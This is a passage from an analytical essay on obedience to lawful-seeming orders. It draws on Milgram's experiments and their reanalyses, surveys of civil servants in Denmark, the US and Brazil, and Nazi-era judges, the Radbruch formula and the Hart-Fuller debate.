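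The main evidence is a correlation. Reicher and colleagues asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and judge how much participants would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where these readers expected more identification with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski object that expert readers expected participants in one of the standard versions to identify more with the learner, yet obedience in that version was among the highest. The objection is fair, but the readers were guessing about people they had never met, so their judgments are weak evidence for either side.

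*New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) describes four online studies in which Megan Birney and colleagues, including Reicher and Haslam, later tested the theory more directly. Participants had to assign negative words to social groups. Some thought they were helping neuroscience, and others social science. The researchers expected more obedience for neuroscience, because people see it as closer to real science. They found this among 198 postgraduates, but the effect was weaker among 396 members of the public, and there was no significant difference among 382 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the fourth study, people who saw the research as typical of science trusted the researchers more and thought the work more worthwhile, and people with those attitudes tended to complete more of the task.

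Those results suggest that identification matters somewhat, at least for a mildly unpleasant task on a computer. Grzyb and other colleagues ran a version of Milgram's experiment whose result is harder to reconcile with the theory. They told some participants that the memory study was a commercial marketing test, and those participants obeyed as much as people who thought they were serving science.

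Researchers also disagree about what the responses to the prompts show. Participants often went on after a polite request but refused after the fourth prompt, the only one phrased as a plain order. Supporters of engaged followership take this as a sign that people were not simply obeying. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can work as a command, and that the fourth prompt was also false, since participants had been free to leave.

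The psychologist David Kaposi listened to 140 of Milgram's session tapes and found little inspiring leadership in them. In The Open University's *Please continue*, he reports that the instruction "Please continue" almost always worked, while people usually quit after the experimenter argued with them. The arguments may not have caused the refusals, because the experimenter probably argued more with people who were already about to quit. Still, a dull instruction was often enough to get people to obey, as it was with the Slovenian circular.

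### Trusting that nobody was being harmed

Some critics have long suspected that participants obeyed because they did not believe the learner was in danger. In 1968 Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that the experimenter's calm showed participants that the learner was safe, since no responsible scientist would sit still while a man screamed. Milgram answered that most participants had believed the shocks were real, and that trusting an authority against the evidence was exactly what he had been studying.

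Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analyzed 91 interviews recorded immediately after Milgram's sessions, 46 with participants who had obeyed to the end and 45 with participants who had not. In *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, Jarrett (2017) reports that 72% of the obedient participants explained their obedience at least once by saying they had not thought the learner was really being harmed, and just under 60% by saying they were following instructions. Fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment, which counts against engaged followership. Only six of the 91 participants used the word "science" or "scientific".

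Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree that participants obeyed because they doubted the shocks were real. In *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American, they report that participants in Milgram's data overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that belief was about as common among those who obeyed as among those who refused. If doubt were the main reason for obeying, it should have been much more common among those who obeyed.

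The two findings can be reconciled, because a participant could believe that the shocks were real and still assume that somebody was making sure they did no serious damage. One told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." Such explanations may also be excuses, since few people want to admit that they knowingly tortured a stranger. Even so, the same assumption would be reasonable in many offices.

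This account fits lawful-seeming orders best. An official who sees that a legal department has cleared an instruction may conclude that someone better qualified has already looked for problems. Such an official may obey without being cowardly or fanatical, even while sincerely intending to refuse anything illegal. If so, officials should refuse more often when they have clear evidence that nobody checked the order or that people are really being hurt. Consistent with this, obedience fell substantially in role-playing experiments by the psychologist Don Mixon when he made the danger to the learner seem real.

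### Skipped steps on the tapes

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Kaposi and a colleague, David Sumeghy, used 136 recordings to test whether obedient participants had run the memory study properly. For every shock, the teacher had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. None of the participants who went to 450 volts followed all five steps throughout. On average, they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their five-step sequences, compared with 30.6% for participants who eventually quit.

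The most common violation by obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, which made it nearly impossible for him to hear it and answer correctly. The experimenter rarely objected. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that the supposedly scientific setting had collapsed, and that the experimenter's silence became a form of coercion. Reading over the screams is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were devoted to the research, because someone who cared about a memory test would want the learner to hear the questions.

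The two groups should be compared with some caution. Violations were rare early on and rose sharply as the learner's protests grew, and people who quit missed some or all of the late stages. Part of the gap may therefore come from when the shocks were given rather than who gave them. The recordings also cannot show whether people skipped steps because they were stressed, because they forgot or because it helped them cope.

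If officials behave similarly, they may carry out the harmful part of an order and neglect the procedure around it. A police unit told to detain protesters could make every arrest but stop recording the grounds. Rules about records and reviews would then fail when they were most needed, unless someone outside the chain of command was checking. It would also be hard to attribute the officials' obedience to respect for the law if they had stopped following the rules.

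### From the laboratory to a government office

Harm is usually less vivid to an official than it was to Milgram's participants. Obedience in those experiments fell from 65% in the standard version to 40% when the learner sat in the same room, 30% when the participant had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate, and 15% when the learner was the participant's friend or relative. People who change a register or approve a transfer seldom see whom they are hurting, and many of them perform only a supporting task. When Milgram's participants had only a supporting task, 92.5% stayed to the end. In this respect, the 65% figure may be too low for office work.

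Officials also have advantages that the participants lacked. The participants came expecting a memory study and had to decide within seconds, with the experimenter a few feet away. A civil servant can often wait a day, read the statute and ask a colleague or a union lawyer. Some officials also have legal training and have sworn to uphold a constitution. Studies of serving civil servants can test whether the training and the oath change how they behave.

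Officials who refuse an order risk much more than the participants did, though. Milgram's experimenter could not fire anybody, and the participants in Grzyb and Dolinski's study knew that they could leave and keep their pay. A civil servant may lose a promotion or a career. Discipline also influences people more strongly in some organizations than in others, as Žgur argues, and a single laboratory obedience rate could not capture that variation.

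Participants also deferred to a scientist who presumably knew what the shocks would do, whereas a soldier or clerk defers to rank. Some critics have rejected comparisons with real atrocities for this reason. The difference matters less for lawful-seeming orders, because an official who is given a legal opinion defers to expertise as well as rank.

More importantly, none of these experiments compared the same harmful instruction with and without a convincing legal justification. The Utrecht liability result comes closest, but it concerned the participant's own legal risk. The experiments therefore cannot show how many refusals such a justification prevents, and their obedience rates are poor estimates of how often a real approver would consent.

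The rates can still show how much depends on independence. If the ten approvers in the earlier example were each as obedient as the Utrecht participants and decided separately, all ten would consent about 39% of the time at the 91% rate and 16% at the 83% rate. At Milgram's 65%, they would all consent about 1% of the time. Even very obedient people would therefore often block an order that needed all ten to consent, as long as they decided separately. But a participant who thought the experimenter would step in if the danger were serious was relying on one man's judgment, and ten officials who trust the same legal office would similarly be relying on that office's judgment.

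## How civil servants respond to improper instructions

Researchers have also surveyed and interviewed serving civil servants about orders that conflicted with the law or with their agencies' duties. The most useful numbers come from Denmark, where merit-based hiring and low corruption should make refusal relatively easy.

### Two requests from a Danish minister

A committee appointed by DJØF, the largest union for Danish civil servants, sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,795 officials and reported in 2015. The questionnaire was completed by 2,611 officials. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, Bischoff (2023) analyzed the responses of the 1,883 whose work could involve the dilemmas the questionnaire described.

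In two of the scenarios, a minister's wishes conflict with the law. In the rule scenario, the minister wants to change some rules quickly by administrative order. The official's office thinks this requires a new law, but the minister considers the matter too minor to take to parliament and insists that an order must be possible. In the application scenario, a favorable decision for a particular applicant would please both the minister and the public, but the official believes the law does not allow it.

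Respondents could agree to help without reservation, help but raise concerns, help only after a direct order and a clear warning, or refuse. Two professors of administrative law judged both requests clearly illegal, and Danish law requires officials to refuse such requests. About 23% of respondents said they would help without a direct order in the rule scenario, and 8% said so in the application scenario.

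The other respondents include some who would help "only after a direct order", an answer Bischoff counted as resistance and did not report separately from a flat no. A minister who insisted would get their help too, so the 23% is a minimum for how many would eventually comply.

Bischoff suggests that the gap between the scenarios may reflect how serious the offense seemed or how likely officials thought they were to be held responsible. The gap may also exist because the minister in the rule scenario disputed the office's reading of the law, while nobody in the application scenario argued that approval would be legal. If so, even a bare assertion of legality made some officials more willing to help. The scenarios differ in too many ways to establish this. Both also made the legal problem plain, so the survey provides little evidence about how officials respond to well-disguised orders.

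In the rule scenario, the odds of complying were 2.4 to 2.9 times as high for officials with other educational backgrounds as for law graduates. Officials in ministries' central departments had half the odds of those in outlying agencies. Bischoff thinks people who work close to a minister are more alert to the scandal that would follow if an illegal instruction came out. That motive for refusing would weaken if a respectable legal opinion made a scandal unlikely.

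Some respondents also explained their answers in a comment box. The 37 who mentioned damage to their careers had 2.7 times the odds of complying in the rule scenario, and the 60 who thought responsibility lay with their superiors had 1.8 times the odds. Neither association was statistically significant in the application scenario. The comments may be justifications more than causes, since people wrote them after choosing their answers. One respondent reported routinely pointing out illegality, but added, "if my superior wants the illegal solution, I carry out the task." The respondent also reported keeping the paperwork, which Bischoff warns does not remove an official's liability.

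Actual compliance is probably higher than the survey suggests, because people tend to give answers that make them look good. Real cases in Denmark also show that officials go along with illegal decisions, though not how often. In December 2021 a court convicted a former immigration minister of issuing an illegal instruction, and the Justice Ministry reprimanded two senior officials for failing to resist it. Six months later, an official report strongly criticized top civil servants for not making sure that the government had a legal basis for killing all the country's mink during the pandemic.

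### What each response does to the order

Officials have more options than the survey offered, and most of them leave the order standing.

| Response | What happens to the order | When it can stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | It goes ahead | Never |
| Object, then comply | It goes ahead, with a delay and a record | The superior reconsiders |
| Delay or do the minimum | It slows down | A deadline passes or the government gives up |
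| Leak | It goes ahead unless outsiders act | A court, parliament or public outcry intervenes in time |
| Resign | It passes to a successor | Nobody else can do the work, or many people leave together |
| Openly refuse | The official's own part stops | Nobody else has the authority to do that part |

The sociologist Jaime Kucinskas interviewed US federal employees throughout the first Trump administration and found several of these responses. Kucinskas recounts in *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), that about a quarter of the interviewees eventually left their jobs. Others felt unable to leave because they had student loans or were close to retirement.

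A senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency questioned an unusual request and learned that the administrator had already decided. Such incidents happened almost daily, and she said that in her office "mostly we held our nose and signed". Even so, her superiors eventually took away some of her authority and let somebody else sign. They didn't have to fire her to get around her objections, because they no longer needed her formal consent.

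Officials sometimes worked slowly out of fear rather than in protest. One official in international affairs, whose political superiors wanted contradictory things, described doing only what was necessary "because it's safer". To an outsider, this would look much like deliberate delay, but someone who is slow out of fear may speed up when the instructions become clear and the threat becomes personal.

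Kucinskas found that open dissenters were rare and tended to have supportive colleagues, mentors outside work and active lives in their communities. These findings rest on the recollections of people willing to talk to a researcher, so the proportions may not hold for the whole civil service. In *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, Kucinskas and Silveira drew on interviews with 79 US and 82 Brazilian civil servants and also found that supportive professional cultures help people act on principle despite personal risk.

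### How resistance in Brazil wore down

Brazil's federal officials have secure tenure and strong staff associations, so they were well placed to resist when President Jair Bolsonaro took office in 2019. For *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta (2023) interviewed more than 100 officials from 15 federal organizations in 2021.

At first, resistance worked. Officials pretended to be busy, sent reports to organizations that could sue the government, and wrote anonymous articles. They also used the law against the new appointees, who did not know the procedures and would back down when told that the rules did not allow something. When one manager forbade an employee to enter information in a database, the employee's colleagues all entered it together, so that the manager would have to punish everyone or no one.

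The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, was a lawyer who had dealt with such resistance before. He concentrated on rules that a minister could change without Congress, and in a recorded cabinet meeting summed up the method as "legal opinion, signature". The environmental agencies made more than 600 important regulatory changes. One required inspectors, who had previously been able to fine offenders themselves, to get approval from a committee of political appointees. Inspectors who had relied on the rules to resist now faced rules that favored the minister. *The Procedural Politicking Tug of War*, based on 164 interviews with Brazilian officials, describes the same contest between officials, who defended themselves with existing rules, and politicians, who changed or reinterpreted them.

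The government stopped attacking whole agencies and began to target individuals. Disciplinary cases in the environment ministry more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, and 10% of its civil servants left in 2020 alone. Interviewees described giving up public criticism and staying quiet. Bersch and Lotta sought out people who had resisted, who then suggested others like themselves. Their interviews are therefore good evidence of how resistance broke down, but they cannot show what share of officials ever resisted.

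Other institutions resisted more effectively. Courts and Congress blocked parts of Bolsonaro's program, and Salles eventually lost his job. *Resisting democratic backsliding from within the state* (Dias and Schapiro, 2026) argues that resistance to Bolsonaro's environmental policies succeeded where several institutions had overlapping authority, so that no single minister controlled them all. This suggests that requiring approval from ten people in ten independent institutions would be a stronger safeguard than requiring it from ten people in one ministry.

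### Colleagues and confidential channels

Mariana Costa Silveira, Gabriela Lotta and four colleagues tested what would make Brazilian officials more willing to resist undemocratic demands. They ran a conjoint experiment, randomly varying several features of an imaginary situation to see how each one affected the officials' answers. The features included whether colleagues and professional associations would support the official, how much expertise the agency had, and whether it had a trustworthy way to report problems.

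Support from colleagues, backing from associations and credible reporting channels each made civil servants more willing to resist openly. None of these had a reported effect on silent resistance such as sabotage, which fell when colleagues disagreed with it. A possible explanation is that quiet sabotage depends on colleagues not reporting it. The findings suggest that a government that wants compliance would benefit from isolating civil servants, as Bolsonaro's did.

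The researchers invited 296,048 officials to take the survey, and 2,481 completed it, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Each person made six judgments, for a total of 14,886, according to Guedes-Neto, one of the researchers. The invitations went to a random half of the federal civil service, but fewer than 1% of those invited finished, and people with strong views about resistance may have been more likely to do so. The survey also took place in 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office, when officials risked nothing by saying they would resist.

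*Navigating challenging settings* (Silveira, 2024) also reports similar results from an earlier experiment with 339 officials in Brazil's environmental and Indigenous agencies. But staff associations helped publicize that survey, so it may have reached people who already valued the associations' support.

Another technique, the list experiment, makes it safer to admit to resistance. Each person sees several statements and reports only how many of them apply. Some people get a list with an additional, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages shows roughly how many people agree with it, without revealing who they are. *Bureaucrats' willingness to resist democratic backsliding* describes two such experiments with 557 federal treasury attorneys during the presidency of a far-right leader. Many of the attorneys were willing to shirk antidemocratic instructions, and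 fewer were willing to sabotage them. The experiments do not show whether the attorneys would act on this willingness.

### Defiance that a superior cannot detect

Officials can avoid some of these risks if their superiors cannot tell that they disobeyed. *Functionaries of Repression*, by Ritter and Tertytchnaya, models this mathematically, using the example of officials who have to ban protests. The regime wants no protests, while a disloyal official would prefer some. Some protests go ahead whatever the official does, and the regime cannot distinguish those from protests the official chose to allow.

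The official's loss is the square of the gap between the amount of protest that occurs and the amount the official wants. Suppose the official wants an amount *ε*, and no protest will occur unless the official allows it. If the official bans all protest, the loss is *ε*². Allowing *ε* removes that loss, but a strict regime, which punishes officials for any protest, then imposes a penalty *c*. The official therefore defies a strict regime only when *c* is less than *ε*².

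A regime may tolerate protest up to *ε*, because otherwise it would keep firing loyal officials who were unlucky. A disloyal official who knows no unavoidable protest is coming can then allow that much protest and blame bad luck. Officials without this local knowledge cannot time their defiance as well, so they disobey less often. In the model, defiance is also safer when the regime believes most officials are loyal, because the regime then has less reason to be strict.

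Ritter and Tertytchnaya tested the model on data from 83 Russian regions from January 2017 to March 2018, or 1,245 region-months. They counted fines, pressure on students, refused protest permits and other administrative measures against supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Regions whose governors did not belong to President Putin's party had about 0.09 fewer such measures a month. Within that group, regions whose governors had earlier ties to the region had about 0.19 fewer than the others, as the model predicts.

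These results rest on very few people. Only about 6% of governors counted as disloyal, and those who also had local ties accounted for about 2% of the data, or roughly 25 region-months. Regions that elect opposition governors may differ in other ways, and governors have much more discretion than clerks. But unlike the surveys, the data record what officials' administrations actually did.

If the model is right, formal approval procedures may discourage the quiet resistance that officials find safest. An official who processes permits slowly can blame the workload, but a human approver who withholds a signature is immediately visible.

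### Should officials resist an elected government?

A long tradition in public administration holds that officials should obey political leaders even when they disagree. Bauer (2026) explains in *Resisting illiberalism* that the German sociologist Max Weber thought officials may warn a leader about a decision but must obey if the leader insists. Weber worried less about disloyal officials than about a powerful bureaucracy dominating weak politicians. In a well-known debate, Herman Finer defended a strict chain of command as essential to democratic administration, while Carl Friedrich put more trust in officials' professional judgment.

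The case for obedience is stronger than accounts of heroic dissent suggest. Voters choose governments partly to change what the state does, and they cannot vote out permanent officials. Bolsonaro had campaigned on weakening environmental enforcement. Bersch and Lotta meant to study only officials who were defending the law, but one interviewee described looking for work that would avoid the president's agenda altogether. That is hard to distinguish from opposing a policy the voters had chosen. Officials who dislike a left-wing government could avoid working on its program in the same way.

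Officials can also be sincerely wrong about the law. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and officials recognize nine of them but mistake 5% of the lawful orders for unlawful ones. They would then refuse about 50 lawful orders and nine unlawful ones, so roughly 85% of their refusals would be mistakes. When unlawful orders are rare, even a low error rate can make most refusals mistaken.

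Bauer accepts that elected governments may pursue even illiberal policies within constitutional limits, but objects to officials who stay neutral while a government removes those limits, since their obedience helps dismantle the order they swore to uphold. Bauer thinks Weber's model gives officials almost no grounds for resisting, and turns instead to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought officials had an ethical role in mediating between particular interests and the general good. On this view, officials owe loyalty to the constitutional state as well as to the current government. Others who question strict neutrality also think officials should uphold constitutional standards, even if they have to disobey.

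The two sides disagree most about who should decide when a government has crossed the line. Bauer cites research that places the line where a government expands executive power and undermines constitutional checks, but a single official may see only one lawful-looking step in that process. Obeying doesn't solve this problem either, because it leaves the decision to the government whose conduct is in question.

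The democratic objection is strongest against secret sabotage, which neither voters nor courts can review. It is much weaker against an open refusal that gives legal reasons, because a court can overrule the official if the reasons are bad. It is weaker still against people whose consent the law requires. They do not usurp the government's authority by withholding consent if their reasons fall within the purpose for which the law requires it.

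## Nazi-era judges, legal positivism and the Radbruch formula

In the Danish survey, law graduates were less willing than their colleagues to help a minister break the law, so legal training may make officials less likely to follow improper orders. Judges have more of that training than almost anyone, yet most German judges served the Nazi regime loyally. An influential postwar explanation, which the evidence supports only in part, is that their training had taught them to treat every properly enacted statute as binding. If that explanation is right, the Nazi judiciary is the leading historical example of officials doing great harm because their instructions had a lawful form.

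### Radbruch's two claims

The explanation comes from Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and Social Democrat who was Germany's justice minister in the early 1920s and lost his professorship when the Nazis took power. His short article *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946; English translation 2006) makes a historical claim and a legal one.

Radbruch blamed legal positivism for jurists' compliance under the Nazis. Legal positivism is the view that whether a rule is law depends on its social sources, such as enactment by a parliament, and not on its moral merit. Radbruch thought it had left German lawyers "defenceless against statutes that are arbitrary and criminal". He wrote that the Nazis had bound soldiers to themselves with the maxim "an order is an order" and jurists with "a law is a law". Military law did not oblige soldiers to obey orders that served criminal purposes,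 but the jurists' maxim had no such limit.

The legal claim is about what courts should do with such statutes, and lawyers now call it the Radbruch formula. It starts with a presumption in favor of enacted law. Even an unjust statute normally prevails, because people need to know what the law is, and Radbruch counted that certainty as part of justice. He then made two exceptions:

1. **Intolerable injustice.** Enacted law gives way when it conflicts with justice to "such an intolerable degree that the statute, as 'flawed law', must yield to justice".
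2. **Deliberate denial of equality.** Where lawmakers do not even attempt justice, and deliberately betray the equality at its core, the statute is more than flawed. It "lacks completely the very nature of law".

Radbruch admitted he could not say exactly where injustice becomes intolerable, but he thought courts could clearly identify a deliberate denial of equality. His examples included provisions that treated some people as subhuman and penalties that ignored how serious the crime was.

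The formula could be good law even if Radbruch was wrong about why judges had complied. But it offers little help to an official who has just received an unjust order. Radbruch would have left striking down statutes to a higher court or the legislature rather than to every judge. Morris (2016) criticizes him in *Accommodating Nazi Tyranny?* for never explaining what judges or citizens should have done while the regime was in power.

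### The informer case

Radbruch was writing about trials of informers. One of them, a justice department clerk named Puttfarken, had reported a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer. A court sentenced Göttig to death. After the war, another court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that Göttig's judges were murderers.

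A similar case became famous in legal philosophy. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband told the authorities that he had insulted Hitler while home on leave. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities apparently sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 West German prosecutors charged the woman with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, and she argued that Nazi law had allowed it. As Gross (2021) recounts, the appeal court convicted her and called the Nazi laws "contrary to the sound conscience and sense of justice" of decent people.

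H. L. A. Hart of Oxford and Lon Fuller of Harvard argued about the case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart, a positivist, thought the Nazi statutes had been law and that calling them void concealed a hard choice. A court could let the woman go or punish her for something that had been legal when she did it, and Hart thought both were bad. If Germany wanted to punish her, he preferred that it pass an openly retroactive statute, so that everybody could see which principle it was giving up.

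Hart also thought Radbruch had overestimated how much follows from calling a rule valid law. A person can accept that a rule is the law and still find it too evil to obey. English positivists such as Jeremy Bentham had been fierce critics of the laws of their day. On Hart's view, an official who receives a memo certifying that an order is legal still has to decide whether to carry it out.

Fuller replied that much of what the Nazis called law failed as law regardless of how wicked its aims were. He thought a legal system needs an "inner morality," meaning that its rules must be public and understandable, apply mainly to future conduct, and guide the officials who enforce them. The Nazis passed retroactive statutes to excuse their own crimes and relied on secret ones, and their courts ignored a statute's wording when it was inconvenient. One of the statutes in the informer case punished people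 who *publicly* undermined the war effort, but the husband had complained to his wife at home. Fuller also favored a retroactive statute, but mainly to mark a clean break with the past.

Fuller's criteria are easier for an official to apply than Radbruch's. A clerk can check whether a rule has been published and whether its words cover the case without deciding how much injustice is intolerable. The unpublished circular that led to the erasure of Slovenian residents would have failed the first check. But a published decree supported by a well-drafted legal opinion would meet Fuller's criteria however bad its purpose.

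Hart later accepted that the report both men had relied on was misleading. The German court had convicted the woman without declaring the Nazi statutes void, on the grounds that she had no duty to inform on her husband and had done so for personal reasons. The philosophical argument still works as a hypothetical, but the case is a weaker example of someone bound by Nazi law. Puttfarken's prosecutor likewise insisted that no law had required Puttfarken to denounce anyone.

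### Judges who went beyond the statutes

Radbruch's historical claim is best tested in cases where the written law favored the defendant. Judges who believed that "a law is a law" should have enforced harsh statutes, but they should also have acquitted people whom the statutes did not cover.

Leo Katzenberger was a Jewish businessman in his sixties who headed Nuremberg's Jewish community. Neighbors gossiped about his friendship with Irene Seiler, a young non-Jewish photographer who rented rooms in a building he owned. A 1935 race law made extramarital sex between Jews and non-Jewish Germans a crime, punishable for men by prison but not by death. Katzenberger and Seiler denied a sexual relationship, Seiler under oath, and no witness had seen one.

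Oswald Rothaug, the presiding judge of a special court in Nuremberg, had the case brought before his own court. To reach a death sentence, the court took four steps:

1. It inferred a sexual relationship from kisses and from Seiler's having sat on Katzenberger's lap, which both described as innocent affection.
2. It turned to a 1939 wartime decree that allowed the death penalty for people who exploited the blackout to commit offenses against life, body or property.
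3. It classed a breach of the race law as an offense against the body, because the "attack" was on a German woman's body.
4. It held that Katzenberger had exploited the blackout by visiting Seiler in the evening, and that it did not matter whether the two had only talked on those visits.

The court sentenced Katzenberger to death in March 1942, and he was guillotined that June. Seiler received two years for perjury. The statutes required none of the four steps, and a judge who felt strictly bound by their wording would have acquitted Katzenberger or at most sent him to prison. Rothaug carefully built the sentence out of existing provisions, but he seems to have chosen the result first and then found the law to fit it.

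In another case, a judge got into trouble for sticking to the text of a decree when this protected Jewish defendants. In 1941 Berlin's food authorities fined about 6,000 Jews who had tried to collect an extra coffee ration, and 500 of them went to court. Judge Willi Seidel ruled in a twenty-page decision that they had committed no offense. Graver's *Why Adolf Hitler Spared the Judges* quotes the justice ministry's answer that the exclusion of Jews was "self-evident even if it was not specially mentioned in the official decree".

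Nazi legal theory also rejected positivism. Peña Freire (2020), in *Lecciones del nazismo jurídico para la filosofía de derecho*, notes that leading jurists associated with the regime, including Carl Schmitt and Karl Larenz, regarded positivism as a product of liberalism and unsuited to the new order. Judges reinterpreted older statutes in light of the Führer's will or the people's "healthy" feelings, and Nazi doctrine put ideology above statute when the two conflicted. Peña Freire also draws on the political scientist Ernst Fraenkel, who described Nazi Germany as a dual state in which ordinary law governed many everyday matters, but the political authorities could take any case out of its reach. Peña Freire concludes that Radbruch was wrong about how positivism and Nazi law were related.

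The legal philosopher Stanley Paulson made a similar case in 1994. He separates the claim that positivism helped cause the judges' conduct from the claim that it excuses them. The excuse mattered in practice because a court could convict a judge only for intentionally perverting the law, and Radbruch doubted that judges who knew no law except statutes could have had that intention. Morris calls Radbruch's arguments a godsend for judges who had served the regime, because they could blame a legal theory for their verdicts.

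Morris thinks politics explains those verdicts better. The regime had removed Jewish and Social Democratic judges, and most of those who remained sympathized with its direction and used their discretion to support it. Fritz Bauer, a Jewish jurist whom the Nazis had persecuted, pointed out that under the democratic Weimar Republic many judges had twisted laws they disliked, so they could hardly have felt bound by the text. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum adds that lawyers who helped push out Jewish colleagues acted from prejudice and gained career opportunities, and that many senior judges came from an authoritarian and nationalist tradition.

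Casanova (2025) defends Radbruch in *Rethinking Radbruch’s Laws That Are Not Right and Right Above the Laws*, arguing that critics such as Morris have refuted a claim he never made. Radbruch claimed that judges trained in positivism found it almost impossible to resist the regime as long as it kept up legal formalities, not that Nazi theory was itself positivist. On this reading, Radbruch's excuse covers judges who applied enacted statutes, but not those who broke the law to please those in power.

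This is a fair reading of the article, and at least one case fits it. In December 1933, Germany's highest court resisted political pressure and acquitted four of the five men accused of burning down the Reichstag, because the evidence was insufficient. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), Hitler and Göring had expected a show trial. But the same judges sentenced the fifth man to death under a retroactive law that the government had passed after the fire.

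Casanova's defense greatly narrows the historical claim, though. The claim may explain the conduct of judges who applied clear but unjust statutes, but it cannot explain Rothaug's. Casanova does not establish how many judges were of each kind, and neither do Morris and Peña Freire. Casanova also does not accept the excuse that Radbruch built on the claim, arguing in notes to the translation that in many cases a judge's failure to see the wrong showed bad character, not an innocent mistake.

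### A secret letter in place of a statute

The killing of disabled patients is a better test of the effect of legal appearance, because no statute permitted it and murder remained a crime. In a letter on his private stationery, dated September 1, 1939, Hitler authorized two subordinates to let selected doctors give incurable patients a "mercy death". One of the two was Philipp Bouhler, head of his personal chancellery. The government never published the letter. In the program that followed, T4, staff moved patients out of mental institutions and murdered them.

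Lothar Kreyssig was a judge in Brandenburg who acted as legal guardian for patients in local institutions. He was a conservative nationalist and a devout member of the Confessing Church, a Protestant movement that opposed Nazi control of the churches. In early summer 1940 he realized from his files that his wards were being killed. On July 8 he wrote to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, that the killings had no statutory basis and that the victims had received no judicial hearing.

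Kreyssig's letter also attacked the Nazi doctrine that law is whatever serves the people. Radbruch connected the same doctrine with "the lawless murder of the sick" in *Five Minutes of Legal Philosophy* (1945). That doctrine is nearly the opposite of positivism, since it allows somebody's idea of the public good to override the written law. Radbruch's account of these killings therefore fits poorly with blaming them on the positivist principle that "a law is a law".

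The ministry responded to Kreyssig's protest by trying to supply the legal basis he had found missing. On July 24 Gürtner forwarded Kreyssig's letter to the government chancellery to try to get Hitler to issue a law, but Hitler refused. Over the following weeks Roland Freisler, a senior official at the ministry, showed Kreyssig a draft law. Kreyssig still asked prosecutors in Potsdam to charge Bouhler with murder, and in late August he ordered seven institutions not to transfer any of his wards without his permission. Around the same time Gürtner received a copy of Hitler's letter, and from then on he insisted that officials comply.

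On November 13 Gürtner showed Kreyssig a photocopy of the letter and told him it made the killings legal. Kreyssig asked to see the original, and added that even flawless legislation could not turn injustice into justice. Gürtner answered that a man who did not accept the Führer's will as the source of law could not remain a judge. Kreyssig refused to withdraw his order and retired. The ministry dropped the disciplinary proceedings against him and paid his full pension. According to Morris, he was the only one of about 1,400 guardianship judges to take this legal position.

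Other jurists had noticed that something was wrong, because guardianship judges could not locate their wards and prosecutors were pursuing cases against people who were already dead. In April 1941 Franz Schlegelberger, who had become acting minister after Gürtner died, called the country's senior judges and prosecutors to a meeting in Berlin. He told them about Hitler's authorization and warned them against acting on legal objections. He worried that they would otherwise work against measures that they sincerely but, in his view, wrongly believed to be illegal. Nobody at the meeting is known to have objected.

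Schlegelberger's worry is good evidence that the appearance of legality mattered. He expected that a belief that the killings were illegal would cause resistance and that an assurance of legality would stop it. The meeting also made judges more likely to refuse or comply together, because the senior jurists took the same assurance back to their districts, and judges across the country would rely on a letter that most of them would never see.

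But these men's legal cover was only an unpublished letter, which they accepted because they already treated Hitler's will as law. On some versions of positivism, whatever senior officials accept as a source of law counts as one, so by accepting the letter they helped create the legality they relied on.

Morris and Casanova draw opposite lessons from Kreyssig. Morris thinks he threatened the program only when he relied on enacted law, by pointing to the missing statute and using his powers as guardian, and that he threw away this leverage by lecturing Nazi officials about higher principles. Casanova replies that Kreyssig had to argue from higher principles because of the photocopy, and that his faith gave him the courage to resist. Kreyssig had already appealed to God in his first letter, so the photocopy did not change his mind about why the killings were wrong, but it did take away his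 strongest argument inside the ministry. An official who objects only that an order has no legal basis can be answered with a document, and then needs another reason to keep refusing.

Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, apparently accepted this kind of answer. He investigated corruption in the concentration camps and arrested five commandants. At Nuremberg he testified that he could not charge anyone with murder for the gassings, because they counted as legal under orders from the head of state. He said he had therefore pursued camp officials for killings outside those orders and for other crimes. Morgen had good reason after the war to present himself as a secret opponent, and Graver discusses whether he did so to avoid punishment.

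### How the regime treated judges who dissented

Radbruch suggested that judges could also plead fear for their lives, but the evidence for such a danger is weak. Graver quotes a 1948 article by Karl Loewenstein, who found no reported case of a judge who was sent to a concentration camp or even lost his pension after resigning. Some judges opposed the regime quite openly and faced nothing worse than a transfer, a missed promotion or removal with a pension. Morris writes that the regime executed only two judges, both for resistance activities rather than their professional conduct.

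Individual cases mostly support this. In 1934 Karl Steinmetz ruled for a Jewish butcher whose knives two Nazi storm troopers had taken. He refused to withdraw the decision, and the ministry moved him to a post 200 kilometers from home. Seidel, the judge in the coffee case, received a reprimand, lost his party membership and had to move to civil cases. The move was dangerous because it ended his exemption from military service. He survived the war and later became president of a Berlin district court.

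Hitler hated judges, but he treated them inconsistently. In a speech on April 26, 1942, he threatened to remove judges who did not understand "the demand of the hour". Less than a month later, he told party leaders not to interfere with the courts. Graver attributes this restraint to Germany's long tradition of treating law as independent of politics, which even a dictatorship found hard to discard. The tradition also helped the regime, because courts that looked independent gave its policies some respectability.

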